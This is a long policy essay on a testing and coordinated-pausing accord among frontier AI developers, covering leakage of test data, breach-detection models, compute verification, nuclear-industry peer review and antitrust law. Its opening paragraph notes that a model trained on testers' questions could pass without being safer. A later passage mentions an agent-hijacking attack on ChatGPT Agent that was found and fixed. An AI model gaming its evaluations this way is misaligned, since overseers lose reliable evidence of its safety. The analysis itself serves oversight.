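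The developer under test may also learn the tester's questions from its logs. If it trains its next model on them, that model will pass without being any safer. In a Future of Life Institute (2025) survey, one developer said it asks evaluators whether it may keep their records. Another offered not to retain any data if the evaluator requested it, but said this was not always technically possible before release. Testers could keep some questions secret and replace them regularly, which matters more when every member gets the same questions.

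Deleting all the test data makes it impossible to settle a dispute about the result. A neutral body could hold an encrypted copy for a year and open it only if one side challenged the findings. That body would be an attractive target for thieves, as would any tester with access to several developers. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other they probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information.

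Testers could also take what they learn to a competitor. According to Clubic, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work, and Anthropic withholds its model architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. An accord could require testers to wait before joining a competitor, but good researchers may refuse the job if the wait is too long.

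### What a bad result triggers

The 2025 exercise attached no consequences to its results. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour without other tools, including a duty for companies to fix the problems testers find. The accord might require a repair and a new test before release if testers find a weak safeguard, and a pause if they find a dangerous capability that nobody knows how to control.

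A developer that pauses alone falls behind, so it has a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities in the first place. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, propose that other developers pause too. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors evaluate models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers receive a warning and pause related work.
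4. The developers analyse the capability and put safety precautions in place.
5. Each resumes its paused work only after meeting agreed safety thresholds.

They describe four versions:

| Version | Why developers would pause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | A developer can ignore it |
| Joint agreement | They have promised one another | It doesn't bind developers that never signed |
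| Common auditor | They have agreed to pause if any model fails that auditor's tests | Everything depends on one auditor |
| Legal requirement | The law obliges them | It needs legislation, and stops at the border |

A common auditor fits a testing accord best because it can apply the same tests to every developer and warn members without showing them one another's models. Alaga and Schuett regard competition law as a major obstacle to coordinated pausing, because competitors would be agreeing to hold back their products.

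A rival can still gain from a pause it has promised to join. Suppose one developer leads another by four months when its model fails a test, and the pause lasts six months.

| What the rival does | Position after six months |
|---|---|
| Pauses completely | The leader is still four months ahead |
| Stops only the work it calls "related" and advances at half speed | The leader is one month ahead |
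| Ignores the pause | The rival is two months ahead |

The rival in the middle row may not have broken any rule, so the accord has to define what counts as related work before any test fails. It could list activities, such as training runs above a certain size, and let the common auditor settle borderline cases. Developers outside the accord also gain, since a holdout that was eight months behind the leader would be only two months behind after the pause.

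If any failed test pauses every developer, one that is far behind might welcome its own failure, since it could halt the leaders just before an important launch while losing little itself. The auditor should therefore confirm that the danger is real, and exempt from the pause any developer that has already shown adequate precautions against it. A rival is also a poor choice for the tester whose verdict starts a pause, because it could time an unfavourable report to benefit its own products.

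A warning also reveals information to competitors. If a developer hears that a competitor's model has become very good at designing viruses, it learns that this is possible, and perhaps that it is close to building such a model itself. The auditor can describe the danger in general terms and give the details only to people who need them to fix the problem. But members cannot stop related work unless they know what the danger is, so some disclosure is unavoidable.

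### Tests that give little away

Members can share some tests much more freely than others.

| What the test examines | What a rival could learn | How members could share it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on a released model | Little that a determined customer could not discover | Directly, after giving the developer time to repair any flaw |
| Isolation of test environments and monitoring of agents | How the developer organises its security | Through an outsider who confirms that each required control works |
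| Dangerous capabilities of an unreleased model | How advanced the model is, and at what | As a pass or fail from a common tester |
| Training methods and data | Possibly how to build a similar model | Not at all, except with embedded evaluators |

Tests of safeguards are a good place to start, since they can lead to fixes without revealing how a model was built. In 2025, CAISI found an attack that could take over sessions of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent about half the time, and OpenAI reported fixing the problem within one business day. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* also reports that testing with CAISI and the British institute led to concrete improvements to its systems. This is the company's own account, but a rival gains little from knowing this kind of result.

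Testers can also practise on models with no secrets to protect. The international network of AI safety institutes, which began work in November 2024 with members from nine countries and the EU, ran its first joint exercise on Meta's Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone can download. The institutes learned that small differences in method could change the results. Later exercises covered AI agents and more languages. Competing developers could use the same approach to agree on a method before anyone submits a valuable model.

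For unreleased models, a pass or fail reveals less than a score, but if a developer submits a model only when it is ready to launch, rivals can still infer from the date alone that a launch is near. A fixed calendar would hide launch timing. Every member would submit its most capable model each quarter, whether or not it planned to release it, and the common tester would announce all the results on the same day. Any model a developer built between those dates would still need its own test before it was used.

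## Detecting breaches and penalising them

A fixed testing calendar only helps if members submit all their models. A developer that leaves its best model off the list, or trains one in a secret data centre, can pass every test. Members therefore need a way to detect breaches and a penalty large enough that cheating isn't worth the risk.

### How likely detection has to be

Suppose a secret breach gains a developer G if nobody finds out and costs it P if somebody does, both compared with complying. P is a net figure, so a developer that keeps a gain of 30 but pays a fine of 100 loses 70. If the chance of detection is q, the breach is worth (1 − q)G − qP on average. Cheating is no better than complying when

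q ≥ G / (G + P).

| Gain if undetected | Net loss if caught | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 60% |
| 30 | 70 | 30% |
| 30 | 270 | 10% |

A heavier penalty can make up for weak detection, but only if the developer expects the others to impose it. Suppose it thinks they will impose the loss of 70 half the time and otherwise let it keep its gain of 30. Getting caught then means an average loss of only 20, and the chance of detection again has to be 60% to deter a breach.

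Wrongful penalties also weaken deterrence, because complying no longer fully protects a member from punishment. If a member that complies still has a 10% chance of losing 70, the chance of catching a real breach has to rise from 30% to 37% to deter breaches. A compliant member would also lose 7 on average, which might discourage it from joining. Members need to take more care in deciding who is guilty when penalties are heavier.

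### Why the time to respond runs out

The formula leaves out time, but a breach discovered after it has succeeded is hard to penalise. Fudenberg and Koh showed that hidden capability can make pacing harder to sustain. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks what it would cost to discover a secret advance early enough to respond to it.

In Gan's model, two countries agree to pause the development of frontier AI while continuing safety research. One is six months behind the other. If this follower secretly resumes work, it needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, not six, because it initially gets about four fifths of its progress by absorbing the leader's discoveries and has less to absorb as the gap closes. The leader's *response window* is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme.

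The window shrinks during the pause even if both countries comply. They keep adding computing power, which Gan assumes doubles every six months, so a secret programme that starts later runs on more chips. A follower that breaks the agreement after one year needs 8.6 months to catch up, while one that breaks it after two years needs only 5.7, even though the gap in capability looks the same throughout.

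Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that breaks the pause gets 3.2 if the other does not respond in time, but if it is caught, it ends up in the race and gets 1.0. The gain from an undetected breach (G) is therefore 0.7, and the loss from a detected one (P) is 1.5. To deter a breach, the chance of detecting it in time has to be at least 32%.

If monitoring finds evidence of a breach an average of *m* times a month, the chance of finding evidence at least once within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). At the start of the pause, monitors that take an average of 31 months to discover a breach are fast enough, because they have a 32% chance of discovering it within 12 months. After two years, they have to be about twice as fast.

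Faster monitoring costs more, and neither country will pay more for it than it gains by pausing instead of racing. In this example, that gain is 1.5. The countries can therefore sustain cooperation only if the monitoring needed to deter a breach costs no more than this gain.

| Months into the pause | Response window | Cost of sufficient monitoring to each country | Below the gain of 1.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
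| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9. Gan then changes one input at a time:

| Scenario | Cooperation is supportable until |
|---|---|
| Main example | Month 18.9 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | Month 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | Month 10.9 |
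| Computing power doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and relies on its own research | Never supportable |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, so both countries have more to lose by ending it. With cheap monitoring, the model stops applying at month 31.8, but cooperation doesn't fail then. After that date, the 36-month pause would end on schedule before a secret programme could catch up.

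These dates are not forecasts, and they are sensitive to Gan's assumptions. Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, and took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan's countries believe that a race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, but the risk in that scenario is 80%. At 80%, restarting is so dangerous that the leader would at first rather stay paused than respond to a breach by restarting. No amount of monitoring deters a follower that knows this. Safety research gradually makes restarting less dangerous, so the agreement does eventually work, but only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

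The model also assumes that being overtaken, even temporarily, is a serious loss. In the scenario, a leader that waits out the full 36 months falls behind for a while but still reaches the most advanced level of AI first. A government that cared only about finishing first would have less to fear from a secret follower than Gan's payoffs imply.

Even monitoring good enough to deter a breach would let 68% of attempted breaches succeed. Reducing that share to 10% at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring and cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it would be willing to pay. Such an agreement protects its members from a government that weighs the odds as assumed in the model, but not from a reckless one.

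The direction of the results is more useful than the dates. Monitoring that is adequate at the start of a long pause may become inadequate, so the agreement should schedule better monitoring or an earlier restart. Limiting new computing power during the pause should also make the window shrink more slowly, although Gan does not model such a limit.

### What monitors can find

Most proposals for checking compliance with an AI agreement start with computing power, because chips are easier to count than ideas. Members declare their chips, and inspectors check how members use them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight sets of proposals and divide the work into three tasks: preventing misuse of declared chips, tracking new chips from the factory, and finding undeclared chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as the computing power needed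 for a breach falls.

A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that stands out in satellite images. One image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. A country that tries to hide its chips can conceal more, and Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone can rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They add that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

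Small hidden computing sites are little threat to a limit on very large training runs, but they could defeat a ban on research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developing about half the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing power than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size. Some ideas need testing on a much larger scale to show whether they work, and those tests are easier to detect.

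In an accord between companies, the members mostly need to find out what is running on machines they already know about, because frontier developers' largest data centres are hard to hide.

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations of computing power | How many chips a member admits to having | A cheater leaves chips out |
| Satellite images and electricity records | Large undeclared data centres | Unreliable below about 10 megawatts |
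| Inspections | Whether a declared site matches its description | They need many staff and cannot be continuous |
| Devices in or attached to chips | What the chips have been computing | The strongest versions don't exist yet |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything the staff know | Loyal or frightened staff may say nothing |

*Inspections* need no new technology, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), though they take a lot of labour. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member request a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, with no right of refusal, but Scher notes that no member has ever used this power. One likely reason is that a request amounts to an accusation, which is embarrassing if the inspectors find nothing. An AI agreement could avoid this by having the secretariat choose sites at random, so that an inspection implies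 no suspicion. It could also keep inspectors permanently at the most important sites, as the US nuclear regulator has done at every power plant since 1978.

*Hardware guarantees* could provide continuous monitoring. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes security features inside chips that would record what the chips do, devices that would intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that would measure their power use. The features inside chips would reveal the most, but members might have to replace the chips they already own. Members could add some of the external devices to existing chips. Baker and colleagues believe both approaches could work, but expect cheaters to be able to get around them until researchers solve several technical problems.

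Members would also have to trust the devices themselves. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests taking apart one in every thousand finished devices, chosen at random. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one of those. That is just enough to deter cheating when G is 30 and P is 20, provided the examiners recognise the tampering when they see it.

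Whistleblowing requires no new technology. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion. He also proposes that several employees from different divisions regularly sign a statement that no forbidden research is under way.

If 100 people know about a breach and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody does is 63%. With ten people, it is under 10%. AI systems are taking over more of the research, so a secret project will need fewer people, which is a reason to set up reporting channels early.

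Combining weak verification methods makes a breach more likely to be caught. Baker and colleagues count six layers of verification: the three technical ones, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If each independently had a 15% chance of catching a breach, the chance that at least one would catch it would be 62%. But a government that could silence its scientists might defeat both whistleblowing and interviews, so the true figure would probably be lower.

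### Verified promises and rules built into chips

The same hardware can support two kinds of agreement, which Aarne and Petrie expect to fail in different ways. In a *verification-based agreement*, chips report what work they have run, but nothing physically stops a member from breaking the rules. In a *ruleset-based agreement*, the chips block forbidden work, such as training a model above a certain size before it has passed a safety check.

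A verification-based agreement can collapse suddenly because its members keep all their computing power. Once one member leaves, the others can switch to the forbidden work the same day, which could start a very dangerous race. But because the others can respond immediately, the first to cheat gains little and has less reason to try.

Rules built into chips make a sudden exit much harder, but one country might secretly find a way around them while its rivals' chips stay locked. If changing the rules requires every member's approval, the cheater can also block the update that would unlock the others' chips. Aarne and Petrie think this risk alone could keep major states from joining.

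They compare the two agreements with a simple model. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side. A side that breaks it starts a race, which is worth V to the winner and nothing to the loser, and there is a probability *d* that the race ends in a catastrophe worth nothing to anybody. If the side that cheats first wins with probability *p*, cheating doesn't pay as long as

V × (1 − *d*) × *p* < 1.

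With V at 1.5 and *d* at 10%, the agreement holds if *p* is below 74%. If quick detection and an immediate response keep *p* down to 55% under a verification-based agreement, cheating is worth 0.74, which isn't enough to make it worthwhile. If locked chips hold the others back and *p* rises to 85%, cheating is worth 1.15 and becomes worthwhile.

Aarne and Petrie conclude that the verification-based agreement would probably be more stable, but this result depends heavily on how much each side wants to win. If V is 2, the cutoff for *p* falls to 56%, so even the agreement with quick detection barely holds. Aarne and Petrie treat losing the race as no better than a catastrophe, and acknowledge that a more realistic assumption could make cheating more tempting.

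Gan's results also count against built-in rules. Time spent unlocking chips adds to the delay before members can restart, and a two-month delay moved the last supportable date from month 18.9 to month 10.9. Built-in rules would be better if a breach could do decisive damage within hours, before anyone could respond, but Aarne and Petrie don't consider that plausible at present. A designer who uses them anyway should let a large majority of members change the rules, so that the cheater can't veto a change.

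### The Soviet weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without an inspection system. The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and joined it, but secretly expanded its own biological weapons programme, much of it inside a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked for an explanation the following year, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Some American scientists found this plausible, and no outsider had the right to inspect the laboratory. In 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the military was responsible. Researchers later showed that most of the victims had been directly downwind of the laboratory.

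The best evidence of the wider programme came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989, more than 14 years after the convention took effect. So many people kept the secret for so long that a 1% chance of each person reporting a breach looks much too optimistic for a closed state. Many knew only their own part of the work, and anyone who talked risked severe punishment.

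The Soviet Union might have faced little punishment even if its breach of the Biological Weapons Convention had been proven. Under the convention, states take complaints to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969 and had little wish to build new ones, so it could not credibly threaten to build them in response. Because detection was unlikely and the penalty was low, even a modest military gain was enough to make cheating attractive.

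Inspections would have helped, but might not have been enough. In 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain agreed to let one another visit their biological sites, but within a few years the arrangement stalled over access to military laboratories. An AI agreement could easily run into the same problem if armed forces keep their own data centres outside it.

### Who imposes the penalty

Koopmanschap and Barten address how to detect a breach but not how to respond to one. In Gan's model, the penalty is a return to the race, which makes sense between two countries, but a group of six developers needs a penalty that falls mainly on the one that cheated.

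Whoever punishes a breach has to give something up, while the whole group benefits. Suppose one of six developers stops taking a precaution that gives each of them a benefit of 4, and any of the other five could pressure it into resuming by giving up 8, perhaps by ending a joint project. The five would gain 20 between them, but one that acted alone would have a net loss of 4, so each would prefer that another did it. If they shared the burden equally, each would give up 1.6 and have a net gain of 2.4.

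Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, study this problem in a simulated race like the one in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, where unsafe work is faster but risks a setback. Companies meet in pairs, and each can promise to work safely. Over time, companies tend to copy whichever strategies have done best. Han and colleagues include five:

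- promise to be safe, keep the promise, and punish a partner that breaks it;
- promise to be safe and keep the promise, but never punish;
- promise to be safe and cheat;
- make no promise and work safely anyway;
- make no promise and openly take risks.

Companies that keep their promises but never punish cheaters are free-riding on those that do punish cheaters. By keeping their promises, they help keep the industry safe, but if every company behaved like them, cheating would carry no penalty.

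In the main example, an unsafe company moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one. Cases are hard when the risk of a setback is between about 33% and 78%, because the companies would do better together if all were safe, but each is drawn towards unsafe work. Han and colleagues find that companies that promise and punish are the most common type in the lower part of this range. At higher risks, companies tend to work safely without promising anything.

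The results depend heavily on how much punishing a cheat slows the punisher. When punishment slows the cheat by 1 and the punisher by only 0.3, promises work well. When it slows both by 1, some cheats survive. A central institution that penalises broken promises produces similar results without any company having to sacrifice its own position to punish a rival. But the institution in the model always acts and places no burden on the companies, so the comparison is biased in its favour.

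Han and colleagues consider open risk-taking the better outcome for companies when the risk of a setback is below about 33%, and they see companies' freedom not to promise to act safely as an advantage. That conclusion doesn't apply to frontier AI, because in their model a setback hurts only the company that took the risk.

An institution could also reward members that comply. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (Ogbo, Song and Han, 2025) compares rewards and punishments in a model where two firms do better by choosing different technologies. For the same budget, rewards produced more coordination than punishments, especially when the budget was small. In one of the two markets modelled, spending more of the reward budget on firms just for signing an agreement reduced coordination. If this also holds for safety agreements, rewards should depend on compliance rather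 than signing.

Rewards have to be given every round, while a penalty that works rarely has to be imposed. The comparison does not show this practical drawback because it gives both schemes the same budget. In the six-member example, a developer gains 6 by cheating, so rewards large enough to stop all six would total 36 every round.

A deposit held by a neutral body has some of the advantages of both. A member would forfeit the deposit after a proven breach, as with the bonds that Mengesha proposes, but would get it back with interest if it complied. No rival would have to give up business to punish the cheat, and the cheat couldn't refuse to pay. The body that rules on breaches should be separate from the members and have the same protections against influence as the testers.

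The penalty should fit the breach. Members might fine a developer for a late incident report and suspend its access to shared test results if it submitted the wrong model. They could expel a developer that secretly trained a forbidden model and apply the trade measures they use against outsiders. A single drastic penalty would be harder to use for a minor breach, and a developer that saw members overlook small breaches might expect them to overlook a large one.

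### How nuclear operators police one another

The American nuclear industry has combined several of these methods since 1979. After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant that March, the companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) because they feared that another accident at any one plant could shut down every plant.

Teams of INPO staff and engineers from other companies visit each plant about every two years, watch how people work, and give the plant a rating. INPO keeps its reports confidential but shares the ratings with the industry's chief executives, so an executive whose plant is rated poorly has to face the others, who could suffer from that plant's mistakes.

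The operators' mutual insurance company requires them to belong to INPO and considers INPO's ratings when it sets premiums. Federal law also makes every operator contribute to the damages from a serious accident at another company's plant, with a limit of more than $100 million per reactor. This gives each operator a financial interest in the others' safety.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs up peer pressure from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because it can close a plant as a last resort. INPO had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment of its management, and this time, early in 1988, the company's president resigned and its chief executive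 retired.

American plants have become far more reliable since 1980, with fewer emergency shutdowns, but not all of this improvement is due to INPO. Regulation also became stricter, and electricity companies had stronger financial reasons to keep their plants running. The system has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, which neither INPO nor the regulator had noticed in time.

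AI developers also suffer from one another's accidents, but several other conditions are missing. In 1979 most nuclear operators were regulated local monopolies, so they lost little by showing one another how they worked. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Anthropic would learn commercially valuable information. The nuclear engineers were also judging a fairly stable technology, using well-understood measures such as unplanned shutdowns.

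The nuclear industry's use of insurance would also be hard to copy. Nuclear operators need cover for extremely expensive plants, so the threat of losing it is serious. An AI developer may be able to do without a particular policy, and insurers have little experience to help them estimate the cost of an AI catastrophe. A government could give developers a similar interest in one another's safety by requiring them to carry insurance and to help pay for damages from each other's accidents.

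A regulator that can stop a company would be even harder to do without. CAISI, the American testing institute, has no power comparable to the nuclear commission's. The EU can order a model off its market, but the developer could still use it internally elsewhere.

The oil industry's attempt to copy INPO is a warning against housing a safety body within an industry lobby. After the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010, a presidential commission recommended that oil companies create a similar safety institute, independent of the American Petroleum Institute (API) because the API also lobbied against regulation. In 2011, the companies set up their new safety centre within the API.

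## Keeping the agreement lawful and open to competitors

An industry that writes its own safety rules may make them too weak, which was the worry about the oil companies' safety centre. It may also write them to hurt everyone else. Competitors who meet to discuss safety can agree to produce less, hold up a rival's launch, or adopt duties that only a large company can afford.

Suppose six developers each spend 30 units a year on a new model, mostly to win customers from one another. If they agree to launch one every two years instead, each saves 15 a year and keeps its customers, who wait longer for better products. Together they save 90 a year, even if the old pace was safe. If it was dangerous, the agreement might also prevent a disaster. A useful test is therefore whether the members would profit even if the agreement did nothing for safety. They often would from a joint slowdown, but usually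 not from a shared test method.

Companies can also use safety tests against competitors. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold influences when a competitor's model clears it. If members know that their own models score 40 on a test of cyberattack skills and that a rival's next model will score 55, they can block only the rival by setting the limit at 50.

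### How American law treats agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, and they assess reasonableness in steps.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so a developer that slows down by itself does not break it. OpenAI's decision to delay its largest training runs therefore raised no problem. Similar decisions by several companies are not enough to prove an agreement, though a court may infer one from their meetings and messages. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) gives OpenAI's charter as a borderline example. In the charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but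 the other project would presumably have to accept its help, and the two would then have an agreement that limits output.

Some agreements between competitors are illegal *per se*, which means the defendants cannot argue that their agreement did some good. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or impose "naked" limits on output, which have no purpose except to reduce competition. In 1990 the Supreme Court applied this rule to lawyers in Washington who refused to take new poor clients until the city raised their fees, even though higher fees might well have led to a better defence for those clients.

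*If not, does the agreement harm competition on balance?* Courts decide this under the *rule of reason*. The plaintiff must first show substantial harm to competition. The defendants can then show a benefit to competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

Safety is an awkward defence even under the rule of reason. An engineers' association once banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering would produce dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this argument because it rested on the claim that competition itself was harmful. The usual argument for pacing, that competition makes developers careless, is similar. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of competition experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, one respondent argued that the 1978 ruling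 may prevent courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition at all. Others thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate safety cooperation.

A shared test method avoids most of this difficulty because it can increase competition. It makes models easier for customers to compare and gives developers more reason to compete on safety. Holland & Knight therefore advise that a court would view rivals much more favorably if they invested together in safety research but set their own development timelines than if they slowed down collectively.

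| What the rivals agree to do | Likely treatment under Section 1 |
|---|---|
| Warn one another about a new jailbreak | Little risk if they don't discuss prices, customers or launch plans |
| Develop a common safety test | Rule of reason, and fairly easy to defend if each decides alone when to launch |
| Launch nothing that fails the common test | Rule of reason, but harder to defend because it delays products |
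| Slow down training or launches together | A court might condemn it outright |

A testing accord needs consequences for a bad result, but these create a legal problem because they are the part of the accord that most resembles a limit on output. One solution is for a legislature or regulator to impose the consequences instead. American law protects joint petitions to government, so companies may ask for such rules together, even if the rules would reduce competition. This protection also makes it easy for large companies to ask for rules that suit them.

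### What the law and official guidance protect

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research some protection. Courts must judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and partners that notify the authorities pay only actual damages if they lose, instead of the triple damages that Section 1 normally allows. Felstead adds that the Act can help defendants recover legal fees. The Act covers experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information, so a joint laboratory for safety tests could probably qualify. It does not stop anyone from suing, and it expressly excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would do little to protect a coordinated pause.

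Companies that want to work with competitors have had no general guidance since December 2024, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice withdrew their guidelines as outdated. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, opposed the withdrawal. The agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 and closed the comment period in May, but they had issued nothing by July, according to AI Central.

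Bringing back the old guidelines would help less than it might seem. Their "safety zone" covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20% of the market, and the test for research was whether at least three independent rivals remained outside the group. The International Center for Law and Economics suggested in its comments a limit of 25% for research. An agreement that included every frontier developer would fail all of these tests. Competition authorities are least concerned when several strong developers remain outside an agreement, which conflicts with the aim of including them all for safety.

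Older guidance is more useful for sharing warnings. In 2014 the same agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes this guidance as a good model for sharing AI vulnerabilities and incident reports, but says the guidance doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate their pace or release dates.

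An American exemption would not apply in Europe. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty prohibits certain agreements, including those that limit "technical development". An agreement can still be lawful if it brings progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves enough competition. In 2000 the European Commission used this exception to let manufacturers jointly stop making their least energy-efficient washing machines. In 2021 it fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. A joint promise to withdraw the least safe AI models seems closer to the washing machine agreement. A general slowdown would be harder to defend, and so would a promise not to exceed the common safety standard.

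### Accusations of a cartel, and of an excuse

Amodei's request for government help with coordination drew immediate suspicion. Ferguson said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because they are asking for barriers against new competitors. He was giving his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic, according to the Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. In the same report, Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to rules written by "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere competes with those companies, so Gomez has an interest too. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse, and PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust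 Waiver* reports similar doubts among lawmakers.

Critics make two accusations, cartel behavior and regulatory capture. A *cartel* restricts competition among its own members. *Regulatory capture* happens when companies get the government to adopt rules that serve them, for example by burdening their rivals.

The evidence that a cartel already exists is weak. In August, a month before he warned about the exemption, Ferguson called competition between developers of language models "pretty ferocious" and pointed to almost weekly releases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). But the same companies might behave differently with an exemption, and some of their cooperation already deserves scrutiny. AI Central describes Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gives a consortium exclusive access to a powerful model for finding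 security flaws, and cites an analysis arguing that this could violate Section 1. Limiting access to a dangerous tool is sensible, but a company that can't join may face competitors with better defences.

The evidence of regulatory capture is mixed. AI Central argues that the White House Accord asks for controls its signatories already have, so if Congress turned it into law, their smaller competitors would bear most of the new costs. But the accord is voluntary and so far burdens nobody. OpenAI has also backed the federal framework of Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) explains that the framework's June draft limited its main duties to developers of frontier models with at least $500 million in annual revenue.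 A company trying to use regulation to burden small rivals would be unlikely to support that limit. However, the draft would also have blocked for three years any state laws on how developers build models, which would benefit large developers.

Felstead makes the opposite complaint, that competition law gets in the way of useful safety work. He argues that cautious companies may avoid even lawful cooperation for fear of an investigation. He suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have tested only released models in 2025 for this reason. That is possible, but both companies also had trade secrets to protect, which would explain the same choice.

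Others think companies are using the law as an excuse. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, says developers don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that legitimate safety cooperation needs no exemption. Stanley Woodward, who oversees the division now, said on 17 September that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting, but that none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. That same week OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver.

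In April, Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) relayed a report that the three were also working together to protect their own property by stopping Chinese companies from copying their models. The Justice Department's acting antitrust chief declined to comment on that project but said his staff monitored such collaboration.

Woodward's point was soon out of date. On 7 October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. That exemption would be much broader than the "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" that Amodei had described.

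So whether a company is using antitrust law as an excuse depends on what it says the law prevents it from doing. Antitrust risk is a good reason to hesitate to join a slowdown, but a poor reason to keep quiet about a new jailbreak and no reason to refuse an outside evaluator.

### Ways to make cooperation lawful

| Remedy | What it offers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advance review | An official answer about a specific plan | Private parties and states can still sue |
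| Statutory safe harbour | Protection in court | Members may stretch it to cover other deals |
| Government convening | Officials who can supervise the talks | It depends on the government's goals |
| Independent standards body | Rules that no single competitor controls | Companies can pack it with allies |

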